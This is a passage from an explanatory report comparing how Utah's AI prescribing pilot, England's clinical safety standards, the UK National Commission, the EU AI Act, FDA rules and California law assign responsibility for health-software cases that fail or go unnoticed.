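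Even if a reviewer spotted the problem, the contract doesn't specify who must phone the man or the pharmacy, or how quickly. According to the state's page on the pilot, Doctronic's doctors will follow up with patients "as needed", which lets the company decide when follow-up is needed. In phase two, physicians must review every decision, but the contract again sets no time limit. If the review comes after the man has taken 30 days of tablets, it can protect only later patients.

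If the naproxen puts the patient back in hospital, Doctronic must report the harm once it becomes aware of it. The contract doesn't require the hospital to tell Doctronic, and the hospital's doctors may never learn where the tablets came from. If the patient suspects the drug, he can complain to the Office using the contact details he saw before the renewal. If neither Doctronic nor the Office learns of the harm, the renewal stays in the monthly report as a success, and "no serious incidents reported" remains true.

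### Where the pilot stands

The state has been slower to withdraw physicians than the company hoped. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, still described a physician approving every recommendation. This evidence is second-hand but consistent with the state's earlier statements. The contract's first 12 months ended later that month. HealthDay reported in November that the state had kept the programme, but not whether the Office had granted an extension. The Office has also set up a working group with the licensing board and begun an independent review of the results, according to Fierce Healthcare. A review by physicians Doctronic doesn't employ would be more useful than another few months of the same percentages, especially if it followed up the patients the software escalated.

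Utah has meanwhile approved more pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three from October. One of them, August AI, is a second refill service that also screens patients for suicidal thoughts, and it needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce human oversight. Unlike Doctronic's software, Nolla Health's writes first prescriptions, but only for eight topical acne treatments.

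| | Doctronic's contract | Nolla's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the drug is issued | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, with no deadline | Next 400 patients, every week |
| Later checks each month | 5% to 10% | At least 10% |
| Who oversees the reviews | The company's physicians | A physician chosen by the licensing board |

Nolla met the licensing board before its launch. Its reviews have a deadline, and the company didn't choose who oversees them. A weekly review would find a mistaken acne prescription before the patient had used most of the cream. Doctronic's drugs can do far more damage in a week, so its contract needs a shorter review deadline than Nolla's.

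## What do regulators and safety standards require?

Utah's officials could negotiate conditions with a single company, but most patients depend on general rules, which differ widely in what they do for someone whose case has gone wrong. Useful points of comparison are whether anyone must identify the ways a case can fail, whether anyone must take responsibility for a failed case, whether that person must have the time and authority to handle it, and whether anyone must look for missed cases once the software is in use.

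### England's clinical safety standards

England has two standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the companies that make it, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, GP practices and care providers that use it. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the standards date from 2009, and the current versions, DCB0129 4.2 and DCB0160 3.2, date from 2018.

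Both standards start with hazards, meaning anything about the software that could harm a patient. The organisation has to consider hazards that arise in normal use as well as those caused by faults. This matters because software can lose a case while working exactly as configured, as the VA's record system did in Spokane.

The organisation records what it finds in a hazard log. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, which sets out what suppliers must submit, requires the log to follow each hazard from detection through to monitoring, with timestamps or version numbers so that a reader can trace changes. The hospital in the earlier referral example might make this entry:

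| Part of the entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A referral gets no decision and appears on nobody's list |
| Cause | The software cannot read the attached letter |
| Possible harm | Doctors diagnose a cancer late |
| Risk without controls | Major severity, medium likelihood |
| Control | An hourly list of undecided referrals |
| Evidence | Staff sent 50 unreadable letters, and all 50 appeared on the list |
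| Risk with controls | Major severity, low likelihood |

The control makes a lost referral less likely, but a lost cancer referral is just as dangerous as before, so the severity doesn't change.

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that software is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The manufacturer writes one for the product. The hospital then writes its own, because it may have chosen different settings or connected the software to an old record system that the manufacturer never tested.

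Each manufacturer and each organisation using the software must appoint a Clinical Safety Officer to oversee this work. The officer must be a registered clinician with training in risk management. This role is the closest thing in the standards to an owner, but the officer is responsible for the safety process, which includes making sure that the log covers undecided referrals. The standards don't make the officer, or anyone else, responsible for an individual patient whose referral is undecided.

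The standards also require managers to provide enough resources and competent staff for risk management. This requirement does not cover the clinicians who read an exception queue, and the standards set no staffing level or reading time for that work. A careful officer would treat an unstaffed queue as a hazard and would not count it as a control, but she would be relying on her own judgement.

Regulators and safety standards are weakest on missed cases. Manufacturers and hospitals must have a way to collect and review reported safety concerns and incidents, so a review starts only after someone notices a problem and reports it. The standards don't require a hospital to sample cases the system cleared automatically, or to compare the patients who entered a pathway with those who reached an outcome.

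NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards between January and July 2025 with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups wanted to keep mandatory requirements. They also found important gaps, including in how the standards cover AI and work that crosses organisational boundaries, and asked for stronger monitoring after software goes into use. A public consultation on revising the standards was due to close on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

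### How binding are they, and who complies?

Official descriptions of the standards' legal force differ. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that following DCB0129 is "legally required". The review describes a weaker duty for health and care bodies to "have regard to" the standards. In English public law, that generally means taking them seriously and having a good reason for departing from them.

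Parliament has since strengthened the law. The duty to have regard to such standards became a duty to comply on 7 July 2025, and since 5 February 2026 the law has allowed that duty to cover IT suppliers. But NHS England says that only the duty to have regard applies to the present versions, and that future revisions are likely to use the new powers. The review is more precise because it explains which law applies to which version. A supplier may also be bound by contract to follow the standards.

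In practice, most NHS organisations appear to have big gaps in safety assurance. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in February and March 2025. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reported that 204 replied and 178 provided at least some data, covering 14,747 uses of digital products. More than 10,000 of these had no documented safety assurance. In the median organisation, 25.6% of products were fully assured.

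These figures measure missing documents, and a product without a safety case may be safe. The standards also define health IT very broadly, as any product that provides electronic information for health or social care. The person who quoted this definition in a request to James Paget University Hospitals (*Freedom of Information Request*) took it to include clerical software. A count on that basis gives a room-booking program the same weight as a triage tool. On the other hand, 61 of the 239 organisations supplied no usable data, and an organisation that can't list its software is unlikely to have assessed it well.

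The people who should do these assessments may have little time for them. When asked how many full-time posts it had for Clinical Safety Officers working on the standards, Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals (2025) gave no number and said the work was a small part of several people's roles. One trust's answer doesn't show what is normal, but a hazard log could easily fall out of date there.

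BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports a later analysis by the same researchers, who warn that the government's ten-year plan for the NHS could spread harm "at an unprecedented scale". This is a prediction, as their survey didn't measure harm. Their narrower claim that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance is well supported, and NHS England's own focus groups also considered the current mechanisms insufficient.

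### What the National Commission recommended

The MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, set up an independent commission in September 2025 to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) considered accountability and how organisations govern AI as well as the safety of devices, and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026.

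HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents to the Commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance. The call received 761 responses, but people who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the 73% figure doesn't represent NHS staff or the public.

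HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes a model in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators have distinct responsibilities. This is realistic, since no single party controls everything that can go wrong. But shared responsibility can leave nobody responsible for a patient, as it did in Spokane. Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality*, a response to the call for evidence, similarly argues that the biggest risk is poorly defined responsibility rather than sharing itself.

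The Commission relies mainly on contracts to define responsibility. According to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, Recommendation 28 is that contracts between manufacturers and providers should clearly allocate responsibilities, including who delivers each risk control. HTN reports that the Commission wanted to avoid leaving frontline staff with full responsibility after deployment.

A contract for the invented referral software could require the supplier to warn the hospital within an hour if referrals stopped arriving, and require the hospital to have a clinician read the exception queue every working day. In Spokane, a clause requiring Cerner to list the contents of the queue for the hospital from the first day would have helped a great deal. The hospital would still have to turn such terms into a rota, because a contract between two organisations doesn't set out what the triage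 coordinator should do at four o'clock on Friday.

Under Recommendation 30, health departments would define good practice in preparing for AI. The Department of Health and Social Care would develop an AI readiness toolbox that providers could use to assess themselves, and providers would share their approaches and risk controls. Another recommendation covers staff training. The toolbox and the training are the natural places to address staff time and authority. For example, the toolbox could include questions about how many clinicians a hospital would need if it switched off automatic clearance for a day, and who could order the shutdown at a weekend. A hospital that assesses itself has an incentive to rate itself generously, so somebody else should check the answers.

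The Commission also wants regulators to monitor AI devices throughout their working lives. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the proposed staged authorisations to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new product would start under close supervision and gain freedom as evidence accumulated, much as Doctronic's software is supposed to in Utah. Manufacturers would report on performance more regularly and have a clear process for reporting deterioration. The Yellow Card scheme, through which staff and patients report problems with medicines and devices, would be improved, and manufacturers who broke the law could face fines.

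Continuous monitoring would be better than approving a product only once. Its ability to find missed patients depends on what the manufacturer monitors, because average accuracy can hide a group that the software often misses. Health Innovation Network proposed tracking clinical outcomes and anticipated failure modes as well as usage. Outcomes are the most useful measure for auto-cleared cases, but a supplier usually can't see them without the hospital's help.

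The Commission recommended that the Department bring healthcare organisations together to ensure that patients have a remedy if their care "falls below what is reasonably expected". This would help a patient whose request sat unread for five days, but it might not help the breathless woman whose request the software classified as a cold, if the practice had taken reasonable care in choosing and checking the tool.

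### What the safety investigators and the government replied

HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) welcomed the Commission's report. HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, said that managing the safety of AI was not the responsibility of any one organisation, and praised the Commission for recognising the need for clear lines of accountability. Both aims are reasonable, but the statement doesn't explain how to set clear lines of accountability when organisations share responsibility.

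HSSIB particularly welcomed a recommendation that the MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors, the study of how people actually use equipment. Such advice could prevent some exceptions from going unnoticed. A manufacturer that watched a few receptionists use the triage tool that Wilson and colleagues studied would probably have noticed that the tool's blank recommendations were ambiguous.

The government replied within a month. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 6 October, accepted all 44 recommendations. Accepting them did not change anybody's legal duties. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that no legal changes take effect immediately, and lists what is due to follow:

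| Due | What the government promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Draft guidance on how manufacturers can plan changes to AI devices in advance |
| Spring 2027 | A consultation on which software counts as a medical device, and in which risk class |
| Spring 2027 | A roadmap with responsibilities, deadlines and deliverables |
| Every year after that | A progress report |

A working group that includes the MHRA, the Department, the Care Quality Commission and NHS Resolution will clarify who is responsible for what. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) says the group will work within the bodies' existing legal remits. That makes agreement easier, but if no existing body has the power to inspect hospitals' exception queues, the group can't grant it. The Department will also work on redress with the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, Henrietta Hughes, who was the National Commission's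 deputy chair and so knows what it intended.

Funding and staffing may prove harder problems than the law. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, which did research for the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed. After its call for evidence, the Commission wrote that governance, oversight or training might deal with some concerns better than national regulation. A hospital therefore has little reason to wait for the roadmap before making someone responsible for its exceptions.

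### The European Union's AI Act

Of these laws, the AI Act comes closest to requiring a person with the power to intervene, though only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used to triage patients in emergency care and most AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name. This is a modest requirement, because a clinician who understands automation bias can still accept a bad recommendation when she has 60 patients to see.

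Article 26 covers deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use the system. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the IT company Cognizant, gives a fair summary of their main duties. A hospital must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Article also requires that these people have the necessary support. It doesn't mention time, but a hospital would struggle to argue that someone with one second per case had the support she needed.

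The duty is to oversee the system, which one competent person could do for thousands of patients. Neither Article forbids software from clearing cases that no clinician reads, or requires anyone to be responsible for each case it sends back. A hospital could comply with both and still leave a referral that the software sent back waiting over a weekend.

The Act is stronger on anticipating problems. Article 9 requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, and Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Deployers have to report a serious incident once they identify it, so an unnoticed missed diagnosis doesn't trigger that duty.

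Hospitals that control the system's automatic logs must also keep them for at least six months. In the earlier invented case, doctors found the man's lung tumour a year after the software missed it. A hospital that had kept the logs for only the minimum period could no longer reconstruct what happened. Other laws may require hospitals to keep records longer, and doing so would be wise for any software that sorts possible cancers.

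None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and a year later for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed both dates, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the meantime, EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale.

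### Federal device rules in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration can regulate software as a medical device, but since 2016 federal law has excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must do all of the following:

- leave medical images and signals, such as heart tracings, to other tools
- display or analyse medical information
- support or give recommendations to a health professional
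- let that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software

The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. The guidance explains how the agency interprets the law and isn't binding. The FDA now says it generally won't enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Under the earlier version, offering a single recommendation was a reason to regulate the software.

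The guidance takes time into account only to decide which products are devices. If a decision is so urgent that a professional can't review the reasons for a recommendation, the software doesn't qualify for the exclusion. For less urgent decisions, the test is what the software lets her review. The hospital decides whether to give her time to review it.

This scheme is a poor fit for cases that software clears automatically. If software puts 400 referrals on a waiting list and no clinician reads them, no professional reviews the basis for those decisions. The supplier could hardly claim the exclusion, but it might describe the product as scheduling software, which a different part of the same law excludes.

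Device manufacturers have a binding duty to analyse risks before sale and to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions once they become aware of them. Hospitals have reporting duties too. But as in England, most of the process begins when somebody notices that something went wrong.

Software outside the device rules may have no national check. Cognizant cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that predicts which hospital patients are developing sepsis. In one external validation study, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis. The FDA had not cleared it, and only the hospitals that used it were responsible for governing it. Any of them could have compared the program's alerts with its own sepsis diagnoses, but outside researchers were the ones who published the result.

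### Voluntary guidance for American hospitals

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance on using AI. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, advises organisations to consider reasonable, risk-based steps towards following it.

The guidance covers more of what happens after deployment than the FDA's does. The Academic Pediatric Association's *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) lists recommendations that hospitals test software on local data, keep monitoring its performance and bias, and monitor more often when a tool is closer to patient care. The last recommendation is sensible for a diagnostic tool, but it could lead a hospital to monitor order-routing software too rarely because it may seem remote from care. Patients in Spokane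 were harmed when a program that delivers orders failed.

The guidance also recommends that hospitals report AI safety events both internally and, with identifying details removed, to independent bodies. The external reports could warn other hospitals that use the same software, and staff may be more candid if nobody can trace a report back to them. But staff can't use an anonymous report to bring a patient lost to follow-up back to a clinic, so the hospital has to do that first through its own reporting system. The guidance doesn't make anyone responsible for an individual exception.

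### California's rule for refusing care

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not refuse, delay or change care on those grounds. A licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must make the decision, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

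This makes a specific person responsible for each refusal, which neither the AI Act nor DCB0160 does. It also specifies the information a doctor must consider, so a doctor who approved a batch of refusals without opening a record would be breaking it. It sets no minimum time for each review. If an insurer faced allegations like those against Cigna, a patient could use the speed of the decisions as evidence that nobody had considered his history, but he would first have to obtain the figures on review times.

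Insurers must also periodically review the software's performance and outcomes and let officials inspect it. The law does little about requests that go missing before anyone makes a decision, though patients can cite separate deadlines for insurers' decisions. The law doesn't cover hospitals' triage software, and state insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay for their staff's care directly.

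### Software that no device regulator checks

Several failures in earlier sections involved software that moved information around, and much software of this kind falls outside medical device rules. US law excludes administrative software, such as programs for appointment schedules and admissions, as well as many electronic records. British rules depend heavily on what the manufacturer says a product is for. HTN reports that, under MHRA guidance, voice tools are not currently medical devices if they are intended only to transcribe and summarise consultations, draft letters, or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The MHRA advises users of these tools to think carefully about what safe deployment requires.

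The reasoning is that a clinician will read the summary before it affects anyone. That is usually true, but a summary can also start another process, as when the false diabetes diagnosis in London led to an eye screening invitation. HSSIB has begun investigating voice tools in hospitals, and says people don't yet fully understand the safety implications there.

The AI Act leaves a different gap. Its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, such as the order-matching in Spokane, although this software can also lose a patient's request. Many products combine such rules with AI, and Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the trade association MedTech Europe fears legal uncertainty over these devices.

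Even software that counts as a device may get little outside scrutiny. The UK Commission found that many manufacturers of AI products self-declare them as Class I, the lowest-risk category, and thought some of these products might need more oversight before use. The consultation due by spring 2027 could lead to stricter control of some of them, because the MHRA plans to look at what software does as well as what its maker says it is for. Burges Salmon notes that the plans also include possible exemptions for some software.

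When software falls outside the device rules, no device regulator has checked whether anyone would notice a lost case, and those rules don't require the supplier to report one. In Spokane, an inspector general with the power to demand documents eventually investigated, but most hospitals have no similar oversight. England has stronger protection on paper, because DCB0129 and DCB0160 cover routing and documentation software whether or not it is a device. A hospital buying such software should ask for the supplier's hazard log and check whether it has an entry for a case that the software can't deliver.

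### The requirements side by side

| Rules | Legal force | Must anyone identify failure states? | Must a failed case have an owner? | Must the owner have time and authority? | Must anyone look for missed cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 (England) | Health bodies must have regard to them | Yes, in a hazard log | No, though an officer oversees safety | Resources for risk management, but nothing on time per case | Only by reviewing reported concerns |
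| National Commission (UK) | Accepted by the government, not yet law | Contracts would allocate risk controls | Organisations' roles would be clearer | Possibly, through the readiness toolbox and training | Devices would have continuous monitoring |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (EU) | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, known and foreseeable risks | No, people oversee the system | Authority and support, with no set time | Providers must analyse performance data |
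| FDA device rules (US) | Binding for devices, though guidance is not | Yes, for devices | No | No | Mostly through reports of known problems |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI (US) | Voluntary | Recommended | No | No set time | Recommended, through local monitoring |
| SB 1120 (California) | Binding on health insurers | Not specifically | A licensed professional must make each refusal | Competence and the patient's history, with no set time | Insurers must review performance and outcomes |
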